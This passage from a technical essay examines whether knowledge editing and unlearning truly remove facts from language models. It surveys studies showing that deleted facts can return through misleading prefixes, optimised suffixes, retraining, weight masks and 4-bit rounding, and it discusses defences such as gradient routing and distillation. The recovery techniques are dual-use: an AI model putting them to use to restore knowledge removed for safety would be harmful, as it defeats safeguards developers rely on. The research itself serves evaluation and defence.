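The contrast is less clear because Luo and colleagues used ReLearn to replace old facts with new ones, so they compared two ways of rewriting knowledge rather than comparing rewriting with erasure. Accuracy on their multiple-choice questions was also often low. In one comparison, editing raised it to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, while unlearning reached only 16.7%. It is also unclear where editing spreads too far most often, since the paper's introduction says near the top of the hierarchy and its results section says near the bottom.

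### A second copy or a conclusion

The answer "Austin" can survive an edit or deletion for two reasons. First, the model may store a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which duplicates what follows from the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. This link may survive a change to either fact, but it is in the weights, so someone could in principle find and remove it. Second, if the model still knows both facts, "Austin" can be deduced from them, so the answer would survive even if someone deleted every stored copy of the direct link.

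Training can lead a model both to memorise a composite fact and to learn how to deduce it. Feng and colleagues taught a model invented facts linking people to cities, then consequences linking the same people to animals. Each city had its own animal, so the model could either learn which animal went with each city or memorise the animal for each person. The team then added the weight change from the second stage to a model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that followed from the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, so the weight change mostly encoded a general link from cities to animals. But the rank of the original animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, although they no longer followed from anything the model knew, so the first model had evidently memorised some composites as well.

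To delete a deducible fact, one has to remove other facts too. Ruihan Wu and colleagues (2024) call this deep unlearning. If $K'$ is the set of facts the model retains and $R$ a set of inference rules, a target fact $t$ is deeply unlearned only if

$$t \notin \Omega(K', R)$$

where $\Omega(K', R)$ contains everything in $K'$ and everything that follows from it under the rules. Suppose the target is that Dallas is in Texas. Deleting the direct statement is not enough if the model still knows that the capital of Dallas's state is Austin and that Austin is the capital of Texas. At least one of these facts has to go as well, and so does one fact from every other chain that leads to Texas. This is like the search for the smallest breaking set of components, but with facts in place of components.

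Fixed rules miss inferences that are only probable. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore used a language model as a judge. They chose 200 facts that each of two open models knew and applied five unlearning methods in several versions. For each deleted fact, they collected the related facts that the model still affirmed with enough confidence, in chains of up to three steps from subject to object. The judge rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the deleted one. If $f(G)$ is the rating for the related facts before unlearning and $f(G')$ the rating afterwards, the score is the average of

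$$\frac{f(G) - f(G')}{f(G)}$$

A score of 1 means the judge could no longer infer the fact, and 0 means no change on average. The table gives three of the results for LLaMA3-8B and compares this score with one based only on direct questions about the deleted fact. The last column shows how many answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

| Unlearning method | Direct question only | With related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
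|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, small added weight matrices, sentences | 0.21 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| NPO, small added weight matrices, questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 93.6% |
| NegGrad+, all weights, questions | 0.96 | 0.90 | 17.5% |

Most methods scored at least 20% lower once the judge could use related facts. The highest scores usually came with heavy damage to neighbouring knowledge, though NPO in the second row is a partial exception.

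Some of the inferences are weak. After one model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, the judge inferred it from the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns the building. These facts make the deleted one plausible but don't prove it, since an owner can buy a building that another firm designed. Averaged over 50 facts, however, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students.

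The judge made these inferences, not the unlearned model, so the scores measure what someone could work out from the model's remaining answers. The model itself may be unable to make them in a single forward pass, because to get from Dallas to Austin and then to Texas, it would need the link from Austin to Texas in its later layers. It can avoid this problem by writing out its reasoning, first producing "Austin" and then retrieving the state with that capital. A model trained from scratch on text that never says which state Dallas is in could reach "Texas" in the same way, so this kind of recovery doesn't show that any copy of the deleted fact remains in the weights.

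## Why an edit in one place can leave the old fact recoverable

Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Spain", but a different prompt brings back "Italy". If models store facts redundantly, there is a natural explanation:

1. More than one set of components can produce "Italy".
2. The edit changes only some of these sets.
3. Some ordinary prompt, or a later change to the model, brings the others into play.
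4. So "Italy" can return.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only about what can happen. Explaining an actual case this way requires showing that "Italy" came from components the edit did not change.

The first premise requires a second set of components that works without the weights the edit changes. The alternative paths through the layers don't establish this, because two paths can share a layer. A better test, which can be run before any edit, is to remove the output of the MLP layer that ROME would change. ROME changes only one matrix in that layer, so the edited and unedited models become identical when the layer's output is removed everywhere. If the unedited model still answers "Italy" without the layer, the rest of the network is enough to produce the old answer.

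Even when an edit changes only one matrix, the second premise needs evidence that later components still promote "Italy" while the model as a whole outputs "Spain". Their input includes the edited layer's output, so they may behave differently although their own weights are unchanged.

The third requires prompts that don't supply the old answer themselves, and we would want to know how often such prompts occur. Reversed questions, other formats, other languages and questions about a fact's consequences all qualify, but experiments with them have mostly tested whether the model also gives the new answer there.

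### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but reverts to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

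They tried three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. They tested seven editing methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and six or seven on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The table gives results for LLaMA3 on facts from CounterFact. The second column shows how often the model favoured the new answer on reworded prompts without a prefix, as a range over the three sets of cases. The other columns show how often it produced the old answer. MEND, one of the methods, trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

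| Method | New answer on rewordings | Old answer after Wikipedia text | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95–99% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 94–100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 84–92% | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| MEND | 51–81% | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning | 71–88% | 49% | 31% | 29% |

The team kept only prompts that had already made a model revert after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures are not base rates. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the prompts, yet with two of the three prefixes, models edited with it reverted more often than models edited with the methods that were. This suggests that some combinations of fact and prefix are vulnerable whichever method made the edit. How common these combinations are among all facts remains unknown.

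### Where the reversion happens

Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the prompt with and without the prefix. They then copied single vectors from the prefixed run into the plain run to find where in the network the answer changes.

Copying the vector at the subject's last token in the early layers made the new answer less probable. Converting the vectors at this token into vocabulary probabilities showed that the new answer was less prominent with the prefix than without it, for example in layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3. But the old answer still ranked below the new one in the early layers. The prefix therefore seems to weaken the new fact at the subject without retrieving the old one there. Copying the vector at the last position had a larger effect, mainly in the later layers, and made the old answer more probable than the new one.

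The later attention layers appear to cause this reversal. When the team zeroed the output of selected ones, such as layer 27 in LLaMA3, copying the vector at the last position no longer put the old answer ahead. They then zeroed individual heads whose output, read as vocabulary probabilities, gave the old answer more than 10%. In the ROME-edited LLaMA3, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. Across the three models and two editing methods they tested, the old answer lost 16 to 25 percentage points. On average, it remained more probable than the new one in all six settings, so these heads account for only part of the reversal.

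The team also took the heads apart. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered by size. For a head's output matrix $W$ and input $x$, this gives

$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i (v_i^\top x) = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$$

The head therefore always writes a mixture of the same directions $u_i$, and the input determines only the amounts $\lambda_i$. For each head, the team selected the 5% or 10% of directions whose removal most lowered the old answer's probability in that head's output. In head 6 of layer 31, the top 5% alone put the old answer among the five highest-ranked tokens in 63% of cases, compared with 2% for the new answer. Some of this contrast arises because the team selected directions that favored the old answer. Removing the top 10% also lowered the old answer's probability in the model's final output by 8 to 13 points, which is better evidence.

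### The old answer is already in the prompt

These results are hard to interpret because all three prefixes bring in the old answer. A late head that writes "Joe Biden" may have copied the name from the prefix, much as the Name Mover Heads copy "Mary". If so, zeroing the head would make "Joe Biden" less probable, and we wouldn't expect the name to accumulate at the subject's tokens in the early layers. The experiments found both, but copying could produce these results even if an edit had removed every trace of the old fact from the model's weights.

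Testing a prefix that names a different wrong answer would help settle this. If "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" makes the edited model output "Angela Merkel" about as often as the original question makes it output "Joe Biden", copying is a sufficient explanation. Xie and colleagues don't report such a control. One could also split each late head's contribution by source token, as Chughtai and colleagues did in Pythia, to see whether the old answer comes from the prefix or from the subject.

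In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested 120 CounterFact edits by repeating the new answer to the model, objecting that it can't be right and asking the model to think again. The first version of the prompt didn't mention the old answer, while the second also stated the old fact. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL kept the new answer in 36% of cases with the first version and 7% with the second. For LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 3% and 41%. The new answer is clearly fragile, but the prompt instructs the model to reject it, and the scores don't show whether the model went back to the old answer or chose a third one.

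Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern after unlearning. They collected 50 cases in which LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct declined to answer a question but gave the original answer once they added an optimised suffix. Removing the top 10% of directions in the active heads lowered the old answer's probability from 54% to 29%. However, the suffix may itself supply part of the old answer, because it was optimised to produce that answer.

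### Outweighing the old answer or removing it

An edit can change a model's answer without weakening every source of the old one. Suppose the layer we edit adds 4 to the logit for "Italy" and other components add 6. The edit replaces the layer's contribution with 9 for "Spain". On another prompt, the subject's key might overlap only half as much with the edited key, so the layer would return half its old value and half its new one. The table compares this edit with a hypothetical one that also removes the other components' support for "Italy".

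| Situation | Italy | Spain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 10 | 0 | Italy |
| Other components intact, plain prompt | 6 | 9 | Spain |
| Other components intact, edit at half strength | 8 | 4.5 | Italy |
| Other support removed, plain prompt | 0 | 9 | Spain |
| Other support removed, edit at half strength | 2 | 4.5 | Spain |
| Other support removed, half strength, and a head copies "Italy" from the prompt | 8 | 4.5 | Italy |

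Both edits look equally successful on the plain prompt. When "Italy" returns with a logit of 8, the logits alone don't show whether it came from the weights or from the prompt.

To see what an edit does inside the network, Cao and colleagues measured each layer's contributions before and after it. If $h$ is the residual stream just before a component adds its output $c$, the component's contribution to token $y$ is

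$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

where the probabilities come from applying the model's final output step directly to the vector. They subtracted the value in the original model from the value in the edited one. The comparison covered ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, with about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

In successful edits, attention in the middle to late layers did most to promote the new answer. MLP layers contributed little to this in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in LLaMA2-7B. In the middle layers, attention and MLPs together lowered the probability of the old answer.

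Some of the apparent direct suppression in this last result may come from the measure. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a component that promotes "Spain" also lowers $\log p(\text{Italy})$. If "Italy" has a logit of 4, "Spain" has 2 and no other token matters, raising "Spain" to 6 lowers $\log p(\text{Italy})$ by 2, even though the logit for "Italy" stays at 4.

IKE changes no weights, so the old fact must still be in the model. Yet Cao and colleagues found qualitatively similar patterns for IKE and the methods that change weights. The pattern therefore seems to accompany a change of answer, and we can't use it to tell whether an edit has removed the old fact.

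### One mask for many edits

Changing one layer can override a fact, which is puzzling if the model has several routes to it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) proposes that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact with a strong new signal without erasing it.

To test this, they trained a mask that sets some weights of the edited matrix to zero. If $\hat W_i$ is the matrix after edit $i$, the model uses $\hat W_i \odot K$, where $K$ contains only zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The same $K$ had to work for 3,000 ROME edits, such as one that makes the model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. Training rewarded the mask for making the old answer more probable than the new one, and penalised it for removing too many weights or changing the original model's predictions. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once and masked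 only one of the edited layers.

The mask was then applied to edits not used in training. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7% of cases.

| Method and model | Share of the layer's weights removed | Prefers the old answer | Same top token as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
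| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The ROME masks also worked for ten relations absent from training, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA. A mask can hardly contain the answers to facts it wasn't trained on, so this is good evidence that the edits left most of the information needed for the old answers in the models.

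The experiment is weaker evidence about where that information is. The mask changes only the edited layer, and most of that layer's weights remain. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the existing weights, so the layer's original entry for Marie Curie is still part of the sum. Weakening the added signal could therefore let the same layer return "radium" again, even if no other route contributes. The result is evidence that the edit suppresses the old fact, but it doesn't establish the first premise of the redundancy argument.

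Holmov and colleagues call the suppressing mechanism overattention. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as in the original model, and later attention layers then contributed much more too. After editing, the new answer had an average probability of 87%, compared with 4.5% for the old answer in the original model. In LLaMA, the increase in attention was mainly in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases, while later MLP layers behaved roughly as they had in the original model.

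A head that receives a stronger signal outputs a stronger one even if its attention weights stay the same, so these measurements don't necessarily mean that heads attend more to the edited subject. In GPT-2 XL, the edits had changed the masked weights only about a tenth as much as the layer's weights on average, so the mask doesn't simply reverse the largest weight changes.

In a final test, Holmov and colleagues applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME needs the masked weights. It evidently relies on them heavily, but more than a third of the edits still succeeded. A random mask of the same size would help show how much of the drop comes from these particular weights and how much from damage to the layer in general.

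### Reversing an edit

Someone who has the original weights can undo an edit by restoring them. Recovering the old answers from the edited model alone is more informative. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for selected edits while leaving others in place, in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*.

They built on a finding by Youssef and colleagues that edits are concentrated in the largest terms of the edited matrix's singular value decomposition. Removing these terms gives a rough approximation of the original model, but it removes all edits together. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept the terms and learned which entries to shrink:

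$$W_{\text{reversed}} = W_{\text{rest}} + \tilde U \Sigma \tilde V^\top$$

Here $W_{\text{rest}}$ holds the smaller terms and stays fixed. The matrices $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$ contain the singular vectors of the largest terms, with each entry multiplied by a learned number between 0 and 1 and each vector then scaled back to its original length. Training made the model's output for the selected facts resemble the rough approximation's output. It also discouraged changes at tokens other than the subject's last token.

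The table covers 100 edits to facts from CounterFact, and reversal was attempted on 50 of them. The first three columns of figures show how often the next token for those 50 matched the original model's. The last column shows how often the next token for the other 50 still matched the edited model's.

| Method and model | Before reversal | Largest terms removed | Selective reversal | Other edits kept |
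|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 21% | 95% | 96% | 74% |
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 31% | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| ROME, LLaMA3-8B | 28% | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 33% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B | 26% | 51% | 50% | 57% |

Unlike the mask, this procedure never trains on the old answers, so the information in any old answer it restores must come from the edited model's weights. Removing the largest terms also removes some of the layer's original content, so the recovered answers don't depend on all of that content. But the smaller terms remain and may still hold the fact.

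After an edit is reversed, a model can produce the same token as the original model without recalling a fact. An edited GPT-2 XL continued the CounterFact prompt "Sal Mosca is incredible at" with "singing opera". After reversal it continued with "what he does", like the original model, which doesn't name a skill. Recovery was also incomplete on the prompts used to make the edits. For Mistral-7B, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell from 7.2 to 1.4 after ROME edits were reversed, where 0 would mean identical probabilities.

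Jiang and colleagues also forced edited models to begin with the original model's first token and let them continue. Without this, the edited models produced that token in at most 7% of cases, but with it, 37% to 57% of the following tokens matched the original model's. A prompt may therefore need to restore only the first token of an old answer to bring back much of the rest. This can happen even if the model no longer stores the fact, since "Biden" is a likely continuation of "Joe" in any case.

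A second edit can also restore the old answer by writing it back in, so a successful revert of this kind isn't evidence that the old fact survived the first edit. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, studied such cycles of editing and reverting in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They compared each model before the edit, after it and after the revert on the fact itself, paraphrases, neighbouring facts and general language modelling. They conclude that editing can be both stable and reversible, though ROME occasionally made a model collapse.

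### An edit where the routes meet

Redundancy matters less if all the routes to the answer pass through a common stage, because a single edit there could change the answer. Hochman and colleagues propose that this explains why the best layer to edit often differs from the layer where tracing locates the fact, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found.

ROME may benefit from such a stage. It edits the subject's vector at the last subject token, where many of the heads that extract the country read from. A strong signal there could reach all of those heads, regardless of what earlier layers had written about Italy.

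An experiment by Cao and colleagues illustrates what intervening later can achieve. Their method MEGA leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's internal vectors towards those for the new answer. They applied it to different ranges of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers:

| Layers shifted | New answer on the edited prompt | New answer on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 2% | 2% |
| 20–36 | 98% | 92% |
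| 31–47 | 100% | 93% |

Shifting layers 15 to 40 also kept the new answer in every case with both of the prompts that cast doubt on it. We would expect late shifts to work if they act after the routes have met. They also show that the old fact can remain in the model even when the new answer is robust, since every weight that supported that fact is still there. MEGA acts only on prompts that a detector judges to be about the edited fact, so the original model answers all other prompts.

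Weight edits have the same limitation. The routes a model uses to recall a fact may meet at the edited layer on one prompt but not on a reversed question, a Hindi prompt or a two-hop question.

### Overfitting, and how to tell the explanations apart

An edit may also fail because it fits the editing prompt too closely. In an extreme case from Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 97% of the edited prompts but only 9% of their paraphrases. After such a narrow edit, a new prompt could still produce "Italy" even if the edited layer had been the only source of that answer, because the new prompt's key would hardly overlap with the edited key.

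In Xie and colleagues' LLaMA3 experiments on CounterFact, the model favoured the new answer on at least 94% of paraphrases after ROME and MEMIT edits. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the edits are tied to one wording. The edits could still work only without a long or misleading prefix, which would fit the weaker signal for the new answer at the subject's tokens. An experimenter could test this by keeping the prefix but replacing the edited layer's output with its output for the plain prompt. If "Spain" comes back, the prefix had made the edit too weak.

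That would explain why "Spain" lost, but not where "Italy" came from. Two further tests, both on a prompt that makes the edited model revert, would help to separate the possible sources:

| Test | Other components supply "Italy" | The edited layer returns its old value | The model copies "Italy" from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "Italy" in the prefix with "Norway" | The model doesn't switch to "Norway" | The model doesn't switch to "Norway" | The model answers "Norway" |
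| Remove the edited layer's output | "Italy" survives | "Italy" disappears | "Italy" survives |

If the first test rules out copying and "Italy" still appears in the second, other components can supply the old answer on that prompt. If "Italy" disappears in the second test, the result is less certain, because removing a layer can also break recall by depriving later layers of input they need. Several sources may also contribute at once, so it would be better to record the logits as well as the final answer.

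## Deleting a fact that is stored more than once

An edit succeeds if the new answer scores higher than the old one. In the earlier example, an edited layer gave "Spain" a logit of 9 while other components still gave "Italy" 6, which was enough on the plain prompt. The remaining 6 would make a deletion fail, because deleting the fact means leaving no set of components that can produce "Italy", whatever the wording, question format or language.

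### What counts as deleted

People call a model "unlearned" when it meets any of three quite different standards:

- It doesn't say "Italy" when someone asks where the Colosseum is.
- No prompt gets "Italy" out of it, apart from prompts that supply the answer or facts from which it follows.
- A modest amount of further training doesn't bring "Italy" back.

Experiments can show that a prompt recovers a deleted fact, but they can't prove that no prompt will, because nobody can try every prompt. Whether retraining restores the fact depends on the training text, since any model can learn the fact again from a sentence that states it.

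Many unlearning methods stop a model from stating a fact without removing it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two of these methods and found that simply rewording the questions, or adding five example questions to the prompt, could raise accuracy on the unlearned material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated text restored almost all of the original performance.

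Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing the weights doesn't help anyone guess the answer. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance variation in training. The definition covers only answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

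In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey gradient-based unlearning up to mid-2026. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed meets another strict standard, equivalence to a model retrained without the unwanted data.

### Retraining on other deleted facts

If a model can state a deleted fact after being retrained on it, the retraining may have taught it the fact again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by splitting the deleted facts into two groups, so that the facts in one group gave no information about those in the other. They retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. If retraining restores the facts in the test, the information must still have been in the weights after the deletion.

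They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One makes the unwanted text less probable while training on text to be kept, one trains the model on wrong answers, and one, called RMU, disturbs the model's internal vectors on the unwanted material. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. For each method they calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy after retraining}}$$

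For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Retraining still brought back much of the deleted knowledge even when RMU was made so strong that it cut accuracy to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing among four options would give a rate of about 28% if the original model scored 90%, so these two methods may have removed almost all of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one fine-tuned dataset, but the contrast is a good reason not to judge unlearning methods on invented facts alone.

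A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. This is a serious limitation if, as the earlier sections suggest, different facts can depend on different components.

Later work has measured how much retraining a model needs to recover the removed knowledge, and RMU still does badly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to regain its original performance on the subject, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on Wikipedia with the biology filtered out. The retraining text itself contains the missing knowledge, so the comparison shows how quickly a model can learn or relearn biology, but not whether particular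 facts survived RMU.

### Rounding the weights

A deleted fact can also return without any training. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. With $N$ bits, the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

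Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200, and unlearning has moved another weight from 30 to 33. Rounding to 4 bits leaves only values that are 25 apart, so 30 and 33 both become 25 and the change disappears. Rounding to 8 bits leaves values about 1.6 apart, so 30 becomes 29.7, 33 becomes 32.8 and the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, so 4-bit rounding can give most weights the same values they would have had without unlearning.

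In one experiment, the team made a model forget the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely its continuations of passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) both make the novels' text less probable. To protect other knowledge, the team combined each method with either training on related text that the model should retain or keeping the model's predictions on that text steady.

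| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, predictions held steady | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

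Unlearning methods that protect other knowledge left models with an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. With unprotected gradient ascent, the target knowledge stayed deleted after rounding, but only because the method had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it should have kept.

Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes, limited to the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with predictions held steady, this reduced the match after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also reduced the score on knowledge the model should keep from 51.3 to 35.5. With the other form of protection, it reduced the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. It seems hard to change the weights enough for the deletion to survive rounding without also changing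 other knowledge.

### Changing the lookup stage

If a fact has many readouts but only one lookup, the lookup is the better place to delete it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For athletes and their sports, they located the lookup in the layers where a linear classifier's ability to read the sport from the athlete's vector rises fastest. For CounterFact, they located it in the MLP layers that contribute most to the answer through the components that later extract it. They fine-tuned only these layers and compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of weights in places chosen by causal tracing.

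Most of their experiments replaced a fact with a false one, such as a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes, rather than deleting it. But the team also measured how much of the original fact remained. After edits guided by causal tracing, a classifier could still identify the old sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of it.

They also trained the edits on sentence completion and tested them on multiple-choice questions. For the athletes, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully, beating edits at the other locations by more than 40 percentage points. This is close to the test suggested earlier for whether question formats share a store. The result indicates that the two formats use the same lookup, at least for these facts.

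Retraining the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes restored up to 63% of the lost accuracy on the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. This result is promising, but the test was narrow, with only three sports. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing regardless of where the edit was made, so it couldn't distinguish between the methods.

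Lookup edits seem to do little damage to other knowledge. On CounterFact, they disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less than edits elsewhere did. However, they do not change any copy of a fact outside the chosen layers, including copies stored in attention heads.

### One update for everything about an entity

Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, try to cover many routes at once by using many prompts. To remove Jackie Chan from a model, they collect facts about him from Wikidata, turn them into sentences and paraphrase them. They then keep the prompts whose keys best cover the range of directions the model uses for him, and about 70 are enough.

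For each prompt $j$, they then look for a change $\delta_j$ to the internal vector $h_j$ at his name that makes the model answer "unknown". The loss is

$$-\log p(\text{unknown} \mid x_j,\, h_j + \delta_j) \;+\; \lambda\,\Big\lVert (h_j + \delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k<j}(h_k + \delta_k) \Big\rVert^2$$

where $x_j$ is the prompt. The second term pulls each altered vector towards the average of the earlier ones, because separate edits for his birthplace and his films might otherwise push in conflicting directions. A formula like MEMIT's then writes all the changes into several MLP layers together.

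Across 100 people, Llama 3 8B's score on questions about the target fell from 79.6 to 15.9, compared with 26.6 for MEMIT. The next table gives the scores by question type, as percentages of the maximum.

| Question type | Before | MEMIT | Consistency-Aware Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 71.8 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Multiple choice | 75.9 | 81.8 | 30.0 |
| Reversed question | 88.0 | 47.5 | 29.6 |
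| Question in another language | 45.6 | 36.1 | 23.0 |

MEMIT nearly silences the model on simple questions and leaves multiple choice untouched. The joint update does better everywhere, but its weakest results are still on other formats, directions and languages, which is where we would expect them if the model keeps separate entries or uses different keys. (Guessing may account for part of the multiple-choice score.)

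The method damages related knowledge. The score for neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 72.2, and in a second comparison with ten people it fell from 87.6 to 53.5. General abilities held up much better, with the score on a broad exam benchmark falling from 65.7 to 65.4. Han and colleagues tested their models with prompts and with a statistical check for traces of the training text, but not with retraining or rounding. The method teaches the model a new response, "unknown", with the same kind of update that Holmov and colleagues largely reversed with a single mask, so I would not assume that it erased the old facts.

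### Confining knowledge while the model learns

All these methods have to find knowledge that training has already spread through the network. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead controls where the knowledge goes as the model learns it, so that developers can later delete those weights. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the unwanted subject, and treat the training text according to its label:

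| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, developers set the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network has already learned to handle other subjects without them. A fact that appears in the training data in several phrasings, formats or languages may still produce several copies, but if the texts are labeled correctly, all of those copies end up in the reserved weights, so developers can remove them.

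Labels are never perfect, but the method tolerates mistakes. When the team trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and reserved weights for Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text still changed mainly the reserved weights. Hiding some labels therefore harmed this method much less than it harmed data filtering, where any missed text trains the whole model. The leakage of Spanish into the other weights also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though that is a very small range from which to predict how large models would behave.

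In the Wikipedia experiment, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as a model trained with strict filtering and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. However, the largest model tested had 254 million parameters. Developers must also choose the subject before training begins, so they can't use this method to delete one fact about the Colosseum on a later request.

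### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first use an ordinary unlearning method on the teacher to remove an ability, then distil the teacher into a student with random weights. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so copies of the knowledge that remain in the teacher but never influence its outputs can't pass to the student. This makes distillation attractive for removing redundant knowledge, because nobody has to find the copies.

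The team removed Korean from a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean, and removed multiplication and division from another model that could also add and subtract. In both cases, the distilled students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the teachers did, and sometimes about as slowly as a model that had never had it.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights $\theta$ only partly and repairing them by distillation:

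$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta\,\text{noise}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the original weights, which makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, this approach was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. When the team tried to remove potentially dangerous knowledge from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, relearning also became slower, but the score on the exam benchmark was 4.88% lower. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to too little repair, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

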